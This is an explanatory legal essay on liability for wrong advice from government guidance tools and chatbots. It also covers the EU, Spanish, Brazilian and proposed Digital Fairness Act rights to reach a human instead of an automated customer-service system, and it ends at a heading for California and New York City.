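The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has offered its Interactive Tax Assistant to the public since 2010. A taxpayer picks a topic, answers a fixed series of questions and receives an "answer" addressed to "you". As Cauble (2026) notes, people without training are unlikely to consult the tax code itself. They may also have trouble reaching an employee, because IRS staff answered only 11% of calls in 2021.

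In *Automated Agencies* (2023), the law professors Blank and Osofsky studied tools like this across the federal government and interviewed the officials who ran them. They found that the assistant was reliable on simple matters such as filing deadlines, but often left out exceptions and unsettled points on harder questions. They call this "simplexity", which means presenting complex law as simple without actually simplifying it.

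In one example, a car salesman asks whether he can deduct the cost of a business degree. He answers a few yes-or-no questions, and the assistant tells him he can. Courts have decided such cases both ways, depending on facts the assistant does not ask about. In another example, a student's swimming scholarship requires her to compete, so her parents tell the assistant that it is payment for services, and the assistant replies that it is taxable. Under a 1977 IRS ruling, the scholarship may well be tax-free if she would keep it after an injury. The salesman may discover the error in an audit, but the parents may never discover theirs, because the IRS is unlikely to question a family that pays too much.

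Suppose the deduction saves the salesman $5,000. If the IRS rejects it, he owes the $5,000 with interest and may also face a 20% penalty of $1,000. The assistant's answer does not bind the IRS. One defence against the penalty is to show a "reasonable basis" for the return, but the answer is not on the list of legal sources that a taxpayer may cite for this. He could still argue that he acted in good faith and with reasonable cause, but whether that succeeds depends on the circumstances. Cauble (2025) writes that people misled by such guidance have limited legal relief.

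Some of the officials Blank and Osofsky interviewed saw little risk in this. One said that "none of the content itself could ever be inaccurate", because agency staff had checked all of it. But the salesman's answer could pass that check and still be wrong for him. Other officials thought that people did not really rely on the tools, which is hard to reconcile with the millions of visits the tax assistant receives each year.

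These tools did not compose their own answers, and a post on the administrative law blog Notice & Comment describes their use of AI so far as limited. The professors' later book chapter in *Simplexity in Automated Legal Guidance* (Blank and Osofsky, 2025) covers research up to 2023. MyCity's chatbot both oversimplified the law and gave inconsistent answers, as language models can.

### Remedies, and the risk of less advice

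Blank and Osofsky propose that agencies let people use an automated answer as a defence against penalties if they reasonably relied on it. This would save the salesman $1,000, but he would still owe the tax. They would also let users hold the agency to any statement that a tool makes to everyone in the same words. They would not extend this to personalised answers, because a taxpayer could enter false facts to get the answer he wants.

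Even the stronger proposal seems to cover only statements that do not conflict with the law. It would help where the law is unsettled or leaves the agency a choice, but it would not have made the cash-free restaurant legal, so the owner would have needed the defence against penalties.

To use that defence, people need proof of what the tool told them. The professors recommend dated answers, a public archive of changes and a transcript that users can download. The tax assistant offered no such record until 2022. *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022), a set of recommendations based on their work, warns that answers that seem personalised may lead people to rely on them too much. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which issued the recommendations, is a federal body that advises agencies on procedure but cannot compel them to follow its advice.

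Kennedy gave the main argument against making agencies liable for every error. The government has hundreds of thousands of employees and cannot ensure that they all give perfect advice. If it had to pay for their mistakes, he wrote, the result might be "not more reliable advice, but less advice", and people who can't afford a lawyer would lose the most. Defending against even weak claims would also cost public money.

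This is a serious objection to full compensation, because a single wrong answer from a chatbot can reach thousands of people and the bill could be far larger than for one clerk's mistake. But an agency can test and correct one chatbot much more easily than it can retrain a whole workforce. The objection is weaker against relief from penalties, where the agency loses only the fines it would have collected from people who followed its advice. The Social Security exception is also some evidence that Congress can protect people from official misinformation without driving an agency to stop answering questions.

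No court in the United States or England appears to have ruled on a public body's liability for its chatbot's wrong advice, and no statute from 2025 or 2026 appears to create such liability. California's AB 316 prevents defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy, but it does not remove the immunity that the state's public bodies have long had for misrepresentations by their employees.

Blank and Osofsky also want tools to offer contact with a person automatically when they cannot answer a question. When they studied the tax assistant, its answer screen listed no helpline. Such an offer would have helped the parent who asked MyCity about summer camps, if someone had answered the phone, but not the car salesman, who, like Moffatt, had no reason to doubt the answer.

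## The EU right to a person when buying financial services online

Since 19 June 2026, EU law has entitled consumers buying a financial service online to deal with a person instead of a chatbot. The right comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2673* (2023), which adds a chapter on financial services to the Consumer Rights Directive, the EU's general law on contracts between businesses and consumers. The chapter covers distance contracts, which the two sides make without meeting, for example through a website or by telephone.

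The directive passed by 548 votes to 4, with 14 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Financial services contracts concluded at a distance* (2023). The right to reach a person mainly helps someone decide whether to sign a contract, and other EU laws apply instead to most loans, mortgages, investments and insurance.

### What Article 16d requires

The right is in Article 16d, on "adequate explanations". Before a customer signs, the firm must explain the proposed contract to her free of charge, well enough for her to judge whether it suits her needs and finances. The final wording, which the Council of the European Union (2023) circulated for signature, requires the firm to cover the information it must give before any sale, such as the total price, along with the essential features of the contract and any add-ons. It must also explain how the contract could affect her, including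 what happens if she pays late.

Under paragraph 3, if the firm "uses online tools", the customer can request and obtain "human intervention" before the contract and, in justified cases, after it. The article does not define online tools. The recitals, the numbered paragraphs before the articles, refer to "fully automated" tools such as chatbots and robo-advice (software that recommends investments). Courts use recitals to interpret a directive, but recitals alone do not create rights.

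A scripted menu, a retrieval chatbot and a language model would all count as fully automated. A voicebot on a telephone line is a harder case, because it is automated but perhaps not "online". A chat in which an employee approves replies drafted by a model is also harder, because the customer is arguably already dealing with a person.

The person must use the same language as the information the firm gave before the contract. This could disappoint some customers, because a language model will often reply in whatever language they type. A Polish speaker in France might discuss a savings account with a chatbot in Polish, ask for a person, and get one who speaks only French. If the bank's documents were in French, the bank has complied with the article.

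Article 16d does not list what the person must know, but its purpose, according to recital 40, is to enable the customer to understand how the contract may affect her economic situation. The person therefore needs to be able to explain the price, the main features and the consequences of missing a payment. According to recital 38, merely repeating the standard information might not be enough, so an employee who can only read out the web page would probably fall short.

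Under Article 16d, unlike under the GDPR, "human intervention" only means getting an explanation from a person. That person does not need the power to approve a loan or waive a charge. The article does not require a telephone call either, so an employee typing in the same chat window would probably be enough.

Paragraph 4 may turn out to be as valuable as the right itself, because the firm must prove that it met the article's requirements. Walters lost his case against OpenAI partly because he had no evidence of what the company had done wrong. Under paragraph 4, if a customer complains that a bank's chatbot never explained a charge, or that nobody answered when she asked for a person, the bank has to show otherwise. That gives it a good reason to keep transcripts and log requests for staff.

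### Does the right last throughout the contract?

Lawyers' summaries of the directive differ on when the right to human intervention applies. CMS Law-Now's *EU publishes directive on distance financial services contracts in Official Journal* (2023) says firms must make human intervention available before the contract, during its term and on renewal. Lexgo's *Financial services contracts concluded at a distance* says the right applies after signing only where it is "justifiable". Abreu Advogados' *New rules regarding financial services contracts concluded at a distance* mentions the right only in connection with explanations before the contract.

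Lexgo reads the article correctly. It gives the customer an unconditional right to reach a person before the contract is signed, but afterwards only "in justified cases". Recital 40 makes the same distinction. Before signing, the customer should "always" be able to reach a person during the firm's business hours. After signing, she should be able to do so in justified cases and "without undue burden for the trader". The recital gives three possible examples of justified cases: renewing a contract, major difficulties for the consumer, and a need for further explanation of the terms. CMS Law-Now seems to have treated the renewal example as a general rule.

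The drafting history supports this reading. The recital in the European Commission's 2022 proposal said the consumer should "always be able to obtain human intervention", according to a comparison of the drafts published by the Council of the European Union. It did not distinguish between before and after signing. Parliament and the Council each added that the help should be free and available during business hours. Parliament also wanted countries to look for solutions that small firms could manage.

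In June 2023 the negotiators agreed to treat the periods before and after signing differently. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note to member states' ambassadors, lists among the deal's key political points that consumers would have the right to human intervention "even after the conclusion of the contract, in justified cases". The attached recital allowed it after signing "but then only" in such cases. The published directive omits those three words, but the meaning seems to be the same, since the condition would be pointless if every case were justified.

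The negotiations also strengthened some of the wording in the preamble. The Commission's proposal, which EU Monitor reproduces, referred to a "possibility" of requesting human intervention. *37 Amendments of David CORMAND related to 2022/0147(COD)* proposed changing this to a "right", and the final recital uses that word.

### A loan for a boat

Suppose a man wants an unsecured loan of €120,000 to buy a sailing boat. The loan exceeds the €100,000 limit of the EU's consumer credit rules, so Article 16d applies unless his country has extended those rules to larger loans. On a Saturday evening, his bank's chatbot quotes a monthly payment and offers him loan insurance. He asks what would happen if he lost his job. The chatbot replies with a paragraph from the terms and conditions, and he asks to speak to a person.

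Someone applying for a loan through a bank's chatbot at the weekend is entitled to speak to a person free of charge, but the bank can make him wait until it opens on Monday. The employee must then be able to tell him what the loan will cost in total, what the bank will do if he misses payments, and whether he can cancel the accompanying insurance separately. The bank does not have to advise him against borrowing. The chatbot can keep offering him the contract all weekend, because the EU directive does not stop the bank from selling when its staff are unavailable.

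If he signs on Saturday anyway, he generally has 14 days to withdraw without giving a reason. He could speak to the employee on Monday, change his mind and pay at most for the days he had the loan. But he must return the €120,000 within 30 days, which will be difficult if he has already bought the boat. A poor explanation does not extend the 14-day period. It is longer only if the bank failed to give him the contract terms or the required information.

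Six months later he notices a €90 administration fee. The chatbot quotes the clause that allows it, but he doesn't understand the clause and asks for a person again. His request now has to fall within the "justified cases". He has a good argument that it does, because needing further explanation of the terms is one of the recital's examples. The bank could reply that the chatbot had already explained the fee clearly and that he just prefers talking to people. If the chatbot's answer really was clear, the bank might win.

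Even if the customer reaches an employee, he is entitled only to an explanation. The employee may agree that the clause is confusing without refunding the €90. If, before he signed, the chatbot had told him there were no annual fees, he would need a claim in contract or for negligent misrepresentation to get the money back. The directive does not provide for compensation, although it would require the bank to prove that it had explained the price properly.

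The recital mentions free help only for the period before signing. But if the bank has a telephone line for questions about existing contracts, another article of the Consumer Rights Directive prevents it from charging a customer more than the basic rate for the call.

The new chapter applies only to the "initial service agreement", not to the operations that follow. Under recital 24, opening a bank account is such an agreement, while deposits and withdrawals are operations. A customer who disputes a cash withdrawal three years after opening her account would therefore find it hard to rely on Article 16d, even though she might badly need to speak to a person. If her card was stolen, the EU's payment rules would help her more. Adding a new payment card to the account counts as an additional contract under the recital, so the right to a person before signing applies again.

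The directive also leaves open whether the right after signing extends to contracts from before 19 June 2026.

### Products with their own EU rules

The new chapter is a safety net for products that other EU laws do not cover, which is why the boat loan had to be unusually large. Under Article 16d(5), if another EU law on a particular financial service has its own rules on adequate explanations, only those rules apply. Recital 20 gives the directives on mortgages, investments and insurance as examples. The consumer credit rules also include such a provision.

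| Product bought online | Law that governs the explanation |
|---|---|
| Ordinary current or savings account | Article 16d |
| Most consumer loans up to €100,000 | Consumer credit directive |
| Mortgage | Mortgage credit directive |
| Shares and investment funds | Directive on markets in financial instruments |
| Insurance | Insurance distribution directive |

A mortgage customer might argue that paragraph 5 removes only the duty to explain and leaves her the right to a person. That argument would be difficult to make, because the right is in the article on explanations and recital 15 treats it as part of the same rule.

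Oddly, someone opening a savings account has a clear right to reach a person, while someone taking out a 30-year mortgage has to look elsewhere for one. The product-specific laws do offer other protections, such as time for mortgage borrowers to consider an offer. The EU presumably wanted to avoid giving firms two overlapping sets of rules. But it adopted the mortgage and investment directives in 2014 and the insurance directive in 2016, when few people would have asked a chatbot about a mortgage.

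Ordinary borrowers may have stronger protection under the 2023 consumer credit directive. Abreu Advogados, a Portuguese law firm, describes that directive's rules on automated tools as similar to those for financial services bought online, though its clearest right to a person concerns automated checks on whether someone can afford a loan.

### Ireland's late regulations

EU countries had to write the directive into national law by 19 December 2025 and apply it from 19 June 2026. Ireland missed both dates. Its Department of Finance consulted the public in 2025 and published the outcome that October, as William Fry's *Department of Finance Sets Direction on Ireland’s Distance Marketing Rules* (2025) describes. The finance minister, Simon Harris, did not sign the regulations until 30 June 2026.

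The eleven-day delay after the second date had a legal effect, because a customer generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until national law contains the right. Someone in Dublin who asked a bank's chatbot for a person on 25 June could not have relied on Article 16d against the bank. At most, she might have had a claim against the Irish state for implementing the directive late, but people are unlikely to bring such a claim over an unanswered question about a savings account.

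*Consumer Rights (Amendment) Regulations, 2026*, a notice from Malta's consumer authority (the MCCAA), describes regulations dated 2026 that were still at the proposal stage, so Malta must also have missed the December deadline.

The Irish regulations put the new rules into the Consumer Rights Act 2022, mainly in a new Part 5A, according to Matheson's *Ireland’s new distance financial services rules* (2026). *New rights for financial services consumers introduced* (2026), by Mason Hayes & Curran, another Irish law firm, lists firms' main duties as giving clearer information before a contract, marketing their products transparently and making it easy to withdraw. It also describes a right to "speak to a human instead of an AI chatbot". A customer who read only that phrase might expect a telephone call and might not realise that the right becomes conditional once she signs the contract.

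The Law Society of Ireland's *Stronger protection comes in for financial-product purchases* (2026) reports that Harris said people buying online should have the same protections as those buying in person. Article 16d does not go quite that far, because an online customer may have to wait for the bank to open before asking an employee a question, while a customer in a branch can ask one before signing.

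The new right is relevant to the work of the Central Bank of Ireland, which supervises how financial firms treat their customers, and the Competition and Consumer Protection Commission, which enforces consumer law more generally. A customer can take an individual complaint to the Financial Services and Pensions Ombudsman, whose decisions bind the firm unless a court overturns them.

The directive leaves the size of penalties to each country, as long as they are effective, proportionate and dissuasive. Countries must make fines possible when authorities from several countries act together against a firm, but they do not have to in other cases. For most other breaches of the Consumer Rights Directive, countries must allow fines of at least 4% of turnover in such joint cases. The negotiators left that figure out for financial services and, according to the Council's note, agreed penalties "without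 any mention of their amount". A country can still choose high fines, but a bank in a lenient one may find it cheaper to risk a penalty than to hire staff.

### Waiting, asking and stricter national rules

A customer must be able to "obtain" a person, but the directive sets no maximum waiting time. California's act will set limits. A wait of several days would surely breach the directive because, under recital 38, customers should receive explanations early enough to consider them before signing. A forty-minute wait is harder to judge. The directive doesn't define "business hours" either, so an online bank could staff its chat for three hours a day and argue that those are its business hours.

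The directive's flexibility helps small firms. A credit union with four employees cannot answer every question within two minutes, and a strict limit might lead it to stop selling online. But the directive applies the same vague standard to a bank with millions of customers, which could easily meet a stricter one.

To use the right, a customer also has to know that she can ask for a person. Article 16a lists what a firm must tell customers before a contract, including its address and the language it will use, but the list does not include the right to a person. Firms must provide a prominent, continuously available function for withdrawing from a contract, labelled "withdraw from contract here" or something equally clear. They do not have to provide a similar function for reaching a person, so a chatbot that transfers a customer to a person only when she types the right words may well comply.

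A bank that actively hides how to reach a person takes a bigger risk. Article 16e prohibits firms from designing websites and apps that manipulate customers or seriously impair their ability to make informed decisions about a contract. One of its examples is repeatedly asking people to make a choice they have already made. A chatbot that answers every request for a person by asking whether the customer would like to see the help page first comes close to this. But countries need to act against only one of the article's three examples, so this argument will be stronger in some countries than in others.

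National governments have limited room to strengthen these protections. The directive aims at full harmonisation, so countries may not add their own rules on matters it covers unless it expressly allows them to. It allows stricter rules on information and on manipulative design. It also lets countries specify how firms must give explanations and how full these must be, and adapt those requirements to the product or the customer. It contains no such permission for the right to a person.

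A government that wanted a five-minute limit could argue that the directive doesn't regulate waiting times, so countries remain free to limit them. A bank would reply that the directive already sets the conditions for reaching a person, and that the negotiators wrote in permission for stricter rules wherever they wanted to allow them. The bank seems to have the better argument, at least for sales that Article 16d covers, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. The government could more safely use the directive's permission for stricter information rules to require banks to display a notice of the right beside the chat window. This would not shorten waits, but more customers would know they could ask for a person.

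Full harmonisation lets a bank that sells savings accounts in ten countries build one procedure for handing customers over to a person, and it gives customers in all ten the same basic right. But if the common rule turns out to be too weak, the whole EU may have to change it. The Commission's report on the directive is not due until 31 July 2030, and the directive requires it to cover the withdrawal function but not the right to a person. Regulators could find out sooner how well the right works by having testers ask banks' chatbots for a person and time the wait.

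## European rights to a person beyond financial sales

Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series* explains that EU consumers have no right to human contact that applies across all sectors. The right to reach a person when buying financial services online does not help a customer whose coffee machine has broken and whose shop answers only through a chatbot. Several other EU rules limit what companies may leave to machines, but each deals with a particular problem. The European Commission's 2024 review of consumer law, known as the Fitness Check, drew attention to this gap.

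| The customer's problem | EU rule | What she can get | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone made a decision with serious effects on her | GDPR, Article 22 | A person reconsiders the decision | May 2018 |
| A lender refused her a loan after an automated check | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | An explanation and a review by the lender's staff | 20 November 2026 |
| An online platform sends only automated replies | Digital Services Act, Article 12 | A way to contact the platform that is not purely automated | February 2024 |
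| She cannot tell whether "Sophie" is a person | AI Act, Article 50 | A notice that she is dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| A shop's chatbot gives her the wrong refund rule | No general right to a person | Depends on national law | – |

### Decisions that software makes alone

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions about a person that software makes alone and that have legal effects for her or affect her in a similarly significant way. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted these conditions in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) in December 2023.

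SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision to refuse the loan.

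The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The lender, which had made the decision, could not explain the score. SCHUFA could, but without this ruling it would have had no duty to do so under the rules on automated decisions.

The ruling matters to customers of any business that buys risk scores from another firm. If a shop employee closes a customer's account solely because an outside firm's software rated her a likely fraudster, the employee's involvement may not exempt the shop from Article 22.

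A chatbot that only gives wrong information usually falls outside the article. Although software alone wrote the answer, the shop has not decided the customer's claim, and her legal rights have not changed.

That changes when the deployer connects the chatbot to the refund system and lets it reject claims. The rejection is probably a decision, and the dispute would be about whether losing the price of a coffee machine is significant enough. EU data protection authorities say in their guidelines that the effect must be important enough to deserve attention, as when someone is denied credit, a job or health care. A €180 refund seems too small to meet that test for most people. But the threshold may be lower than those examples suggest. In 2025 the Court of Justice considered the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit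 check. It held that such a customer is entitled to an explanation of how the company actually used her data. If a public agency's chatbot rejected a claim for housing benefit, the decision would plainly have a legal effect, whatever the amount.

Even when all three conditions are met, a company may automate the decision if doing so is necessary for a contract, the customer has explicitly consented, or a law allows it. In the first two cases, the customer can have a person review the decision. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording the article so that a company could rely on the contract exception even if an employee could have made the decision.

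### A refused loan

The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which countries must apply from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers a more specific right. It covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, including many "buy now, pay later" plans that the older rules left out.

When a lender's check on whether an applicant can afford a loan "involves" automated processing of personal data, the applicant can ask for human intervention. The lender must then explain the check clearly, including its logic and risks, listen to the applicant's point of view, and review the check and the decision if asked. If it rejects the application, it must also tell the applicant that it used automated processing and how to contest the result.

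The word "involves" makes this right considerably wider than Article 22 of the GDPR. A shopper refused a €90 instalment plan for a pair of boots would struggle to show the significant effect that Article 22 requires. She also could not use Article 22 if an employee had seriously considered her application alongside the software's score. The credit directive requires neither a significant effect nor a decision made by software alone.

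The right could also protect her from a misleading chatbot. If she asks the chatbot why the lender refused her, a language model without access to her file may give a plausible but wrong reason, such as too many existing debts. She might then spend months paying off debts that didn't affect the decision. Human intervention should give her the real reason, if the employee can see how the software reached its result and doesn't just copy the chatbot's answer.

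But the right is limited to the credit check and the loan decision, so it does not help a borrower who disputes a late fee on an existing loan. The lender can also confirm its refusal after the review. Whether employees really reconsider software's recommendations is a separate question.

### Platforms and their contact points

Article 12 of the Digital Services Act requires "intermediary services" to give users a way to communicate with them directly and quickly. The term covers companies that carry or host other people's content, such as social networks, marketplaces and internet providers. Users must be able to choose a means of communication that does not rely solely on automated tools.

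A platform can still have a chatbot answer users first. It could comply by also offering an email address that staff read and answer reasonably quickly, since the article sets no time limit and does not require a telephone line. Under the preamble, the platform should also make clear when a user is communicating with a chatbot.

If the coffee machine came from an independent seller on a marketplace, the buyer could use Article 12 to reach the marketplace but not the seller. A shop that sells only its own stock on its own website is not an intermediary for those sales, so the article does not apply to it.

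Users have an additional protection when they complain about a removed post or suspended account. Under Article 20, all but the smallest platforms must have qualified staff supervise decisions on these complaints, and may not decide them by automated means alone.

Danny Mekić, a Dutch user of the social network X, has enforced Article 12 in court. In 2023 X made his account harder to find after he posted about a proposed EU law on child abuse images, and sent him uninformative standard replies when he asked why. In July 2024 an Amsterdam court held that X had breached Article 12, among other provisions. He also won a parallel case, in which the court treated the restriction itself as an automated decision under the GDPR because it significantly affected someone who used his account for work.

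No authority appears to have fined a platform specifically for an automated contact point. Public enforcement has concentrated on other parts of the act. The Commission's first fine, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned misleading verification badges, an inadequate advertising archive and researchers' access to data.

### A notice that the customer is talking to a machine

Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of an AI system that deals directly with people must design it so that they are told clearly, no later than their first interaction, that they are dealing with AI. The provider is often the developer, but can also be a shop that commissioned the chatbot.

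The chatbot disclosure duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Amendments adopted that year postponed other parts of the AI Act and gave providers of some existing systems more time to mark AI-generated content, but left this date unchanged. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. As of early December 2026, four months after the duty took effect, no authority appears to have announced a fine under it.

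An exception applies where it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person that she is dealing with AI. A window labelled "virtual assistant" with a robot icon might qualify, but a shop that gives its chatbot a woman's name and photograph would find it much harder to argue that the exception applies.

The act's definition of AI creates another gap, because it excludes software that only follows rules written by people. A scripted menu that introduces itself as Sophie could therefore fall outside Article 50, although the rules on misleading practices might still apply.

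A customer who is told she is talking to a chatbot knows to ask for a person, but the AI Act does not require the institution to make one available.

### The ordinary online shop

Article 6(1)(c) of the Consumer Rights Directive is the closest the EU has to a general rule on contacting shops. It requires a shop to give customers, before an online sale, contact details that let them reach it quickly and communicate with it efficiently.

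In 2019 the Court of Justice considered a complaint by German consumer associations that Amazon did not display a telephone number clearly enough. It held that a shop did not always need to offer a telephone line, and could use online chat or a call-back service if these let customers reach it quickly and efficiently. *Does your chatbot have to let customers reach a human?*, a guide by Unless, which sells customer service AI, concludes that a well-built chatbot can satisfy the directive but that one "with no way past it" is risky.

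However, that guide quotes an older version of the article, under which shops had to list a telephone number and email address only "where available". Since May 2022 they have had to list both. But the article does not require a person to answer the phone, so a voicebot might comply if it deals with customers efficiently. A customer stuck in a loop of unhelpful answers could argue that it doesn't, but the rule covers the information shops must give before a sale, and her complaint would be about service after it.

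### Spain's three-minute rule

Spain's Law 10/2025 goes much further. It covers service after a sale, applies to chats as well as telephone calls, and sets a time limit. It also bans companies from using answering machines or similar systems as their only form of customer service (*Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre*, in the official gazette, BOE, 2025).

The law took effect on 28 December 2025, according to CAEB's *Principales novedades introducidas por la Ley 10/2025* (2026), a notice from a Balearic business association. The binding transitional provision gives companies twelve months to adapt, although the preamble mentions six. Kiwa's *Ley 10/2025 de Servicios de Atención a la Clientela*, a guide from a certification company, puts the deadline at 28 December 2026. A customer therefore could not yet insist on the new standards in early December 2026.

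The Spanish law covers companies of any size that supply water, gas or electricity, carry passengers, deliver post, or provide telecommunications or financial services. It also covers other companies that sell mainly to consumers if, alone or with their corporate group, they had at least 250 employees, more than €50 million in turnover or a balance sheet above €43 million in the previous year. Foreign companies that sell in Spain are covered too, so the law applies to a Dublin-based airline's flights from Mallorca.

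The article on personal service requires companies to let a customer ask for a person from the main menu and at any point in the conversation. That person must answer in real time and identify themselves at the start. An email reply two days later would therefore not comply, though it might satisfy the Digital Services Act. If the customer is unhappy with the answer, she can ask for a supervisor or a quality department during the same conversation. If nobody can take over within three minutes, the company may contact her later the same working day, but it must not cut her off because she has waited too long.

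The right to a supervisor is unusual, and it is useful because it lets a customer take her question to someone more senior if the employee only repeats the chatbot's wrong answer.

Two time limits apply to a telephone call. The company must answer 95% of calls "on average" in under three minutes. A voicebot may answer if it lets the caller explain her problem and ask for an employee. Once she asks, the company has another three minutes to provide a person, again for 95% of requests "on average". A caller could therefore wait nearly six minutes without the company missing either target. In a chat window, the chatbot answers at once, so only the second limit matters.

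The wording can be read in two ways because it combines a percentage with an average. Suppose 100 customers ask a chatbot for a person. Sixty wait one minute, 35 wait six minutes and five never get through. If 95% of customers must each wait less than three minutes, the company has failed, because only 60% did. But the 95 customers who got through waited an average of about 2 minutes 50 seconds, so the company could argue that it has complied. The first reading fits the law's purpose better, and the government could settle the question by regulation.

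Spain's rules on customer service hours are also stricter than the EU rules on financial sales, which let a bank sell a loan on Saturday evening and provide a person on Monday. In Spain, customer service must be available during the company's trading hours, and an online business counts as trading whenever customers can buy from it. Read literally, this requires a large shop that takes orders overnight to have a person available then too. Companies will probably look for a narrower reading, since few have staffed their chats overnight.

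Other provisions would help a customer prove what happened. She can ask for a receipt showing the content, date and time of her complaint. If she agrees, the company must record a call or chat and keep the recording at least until it has told her the outcome. It must normally resolve a complaint within 15 working days, or five days for a billing dispute, and may not reject it with a generic answer. In a dispute over whether the company followed the law, the company must prove that it did. The Santander customer whose complaint failed in Britain had no transcript. Under rules like these, he could at least have asked for proof of his request.

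The law protects people less before they buy, because it defines customers as those who have bought something, signed a contract or received a personalised offer. A passenger like Moffatt, who asks a chatbot a general question about fares before booking, would not usually qualify. The EU right for financial services, by contrast, is strongest before the contract and becomes conditional afterwards.

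Financial firms and telecommunications companies follow their own sector's rules first, and Law 10/2025 applies to whatever those rules don't cover. The law also covers the state administration but, according to the preamble, only when it acts as a business. A state railway would have to provide a person, but the tax office probably wouldn't.

Spain's general consumer law sets the fines at €150 to €10,000 for minor breaches, up to €100,000 for serious ones and up to €1 million for very serious ones. They can go higher if the company made a large profit from the breach. Financial supervisors deal with banks and insurers separately. A few call-centre employees cost roughly €100,000 a year, so a large retailer might find the lower fines cheaper than hiring enough staff.

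Publicity may put more pressure on companies. Most must measure their service every year, have an accredited auditor check the figures, and publish the results. The audit must cover the standards on waiting times and complaints. It need not cover the duty to give customers truthful information about problems with a service, which is in a different chapter. A company could therefore publish excellent waiting times while its chatbot misstated the refund policy.

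Brazil set minimum hours for human service earlier. Its Decree 11,034 of 2022 required companies in federally regulated sectors, such as airlines, banks and telephone companies, to staff their customer lines with people for at least eight hours a day. They also had to offer at least one channel around the clock, which could be automated. A fixed minimum is easier to check than Spain's average, because an inspector only has to call during the stated hours. But a Brazilian customer whose internet fails at night may have to wait until morning to reach a person, whereas the Spanish law requires essential services to take reports of interruptions 24 hours a day. Brazil's previous decree, from 2008, had required companies to keep their telephone lines open day and night, so the 2022 rules were weaker in this respect.

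### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Commission proposed its Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. Elisabeth Grossmann, an Austrian member of the European Parliament, said in a statement published by her party, the SPÖ (2026), that the proposal includes a right to a human contact person. The headline of Bergt's *EU-Kommission stellt Digitalgesetz vor* (2026), in the German newspaper *taz*, also refers to "more human service". Such a right would fill the gap that the Fitness Check found. Its practical value will depend on details that Grossmann did not give in her statement, such as how long a customer may have to wait and whether small shops are exempt.

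It is not yet law, and the Parliament and the Council can still change or remove it. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the act would apply 12 months after it enters into force. Under a timetable cited in *Digitalregeln* (2026), by Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, it would be fully binding by 2030 at the latest.

The proposal is a regulation, so it would apply directly, without the wait for national legislation that Irish bank customers faced in June 2026. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) says the Commission also chose a regulation because it wants to enforce some of the rules itself. It could fine a company up to 6% of worldwide turnover for breaches that affect consumers across much of the EU, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog explains. That would be a far greater risk for a large retailer than the fines in Spain.

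Article 10 of the proposal would also prohibit all businesses from designing websites or apps that deceive or manipulate consumers, including by repeatedly asking them to reconsider a choice. It would replace the existing EU ban on such designs in financial sales, and could apply to any shop's chatbot that keeps offering the help page instead of a person.

Consumer advocates had been pressing for action since well before the proposal. The Commission's 2025 consultation listed the use of chatbots for customer service among the problems with digital contracts, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission consults on Digital Fairness Act* (2025). In *Public consultation*, Finland's competition and consumer authority (KKV) called for clear general rules on AI in areas including customer self-service, and pointed out that consumers often face standard contracts they can only accept or reject.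 These customers can't negotiate for better support, so they get it only if the company offers it or the law requires it.

Grossmann says that passengers seeking compensation for a cancelled flight often get stuck in an endless chatbot loop, and that many eventually give up. If so, an airline can profit from a bad chatbot both by saving on staff and by keeping money it owes. This is a strong argument for a right to human contact, though Grossmann gives no figure for how many passengers give up. She cites an estimate that unfair online practices cost EU consumers almost €8 billion a year, but that covers everything from subscription traps to manipulative design.

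Businesses mostly object to the act as a whole. In March 2026, industry groups asked the Commission to pause the plan and enforce existing rules first, while consumer and digital rights groups wanted new, specific duties, according to Brandstätter's *New EU consumer law's scope and ambition splits industry and advocacy groups* (2026). CCIA Europe, which represents technology companies, repeated the objection on the day of the proposal. Peters's *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules Despite Commission’s Recent Pledge* (2026) sets out its complaint that the act duplicates existing law and would put AI chatbots under several national and EU authorities at once. In APA-OTS's *Digital Fairness Act stellt Handel vor rechtlichen Systemwechsel* (2026), the association of German online retailers objects to the act's vague legal terms, arguing, for example, that shops cannot know with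 enough certainty whether vulnerable people see an advertisement. Neither statement specifically objects to the right to reach a person.

The complaint that the act duplicates existing law is weak on human contact. An ordinary shopper with a broken coffee machine has no automated decision to contest, no loan application and often no platform to contact, so existing EU law gives her no right to reach a person. In *Digitalregeln*, the law professor Christoph Busch says the act covers matters that the Digital Services Act and the AI Act do not regulate, although his examples are influencers, game currencies and AI shopping agents rather than human contact.

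CCIA Europe has a better point about the number of authorities. Data protection authorities enforce Article 22, while national digital services coordinators, AI regulators and consumer authorities handle the other rules. If a chatbot posed as a person, rejected a customer's claim and then refused to transfer her to staff, she might have to work out which of three offices to write to.

A fair objection to the right is its cost to small businesses. A family-run shop can't staff a chat all day, and if it had to, it might close the chat, leaving customers to wait longer for an answer by email. Spain largely avoids this problem by exempting smaller companies outside essential services. The EU could do the same, or let small shops promise a call back within a day instead of a person within minutes.

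## California's Right to Human Customer Service Act and New York City's proposed rule

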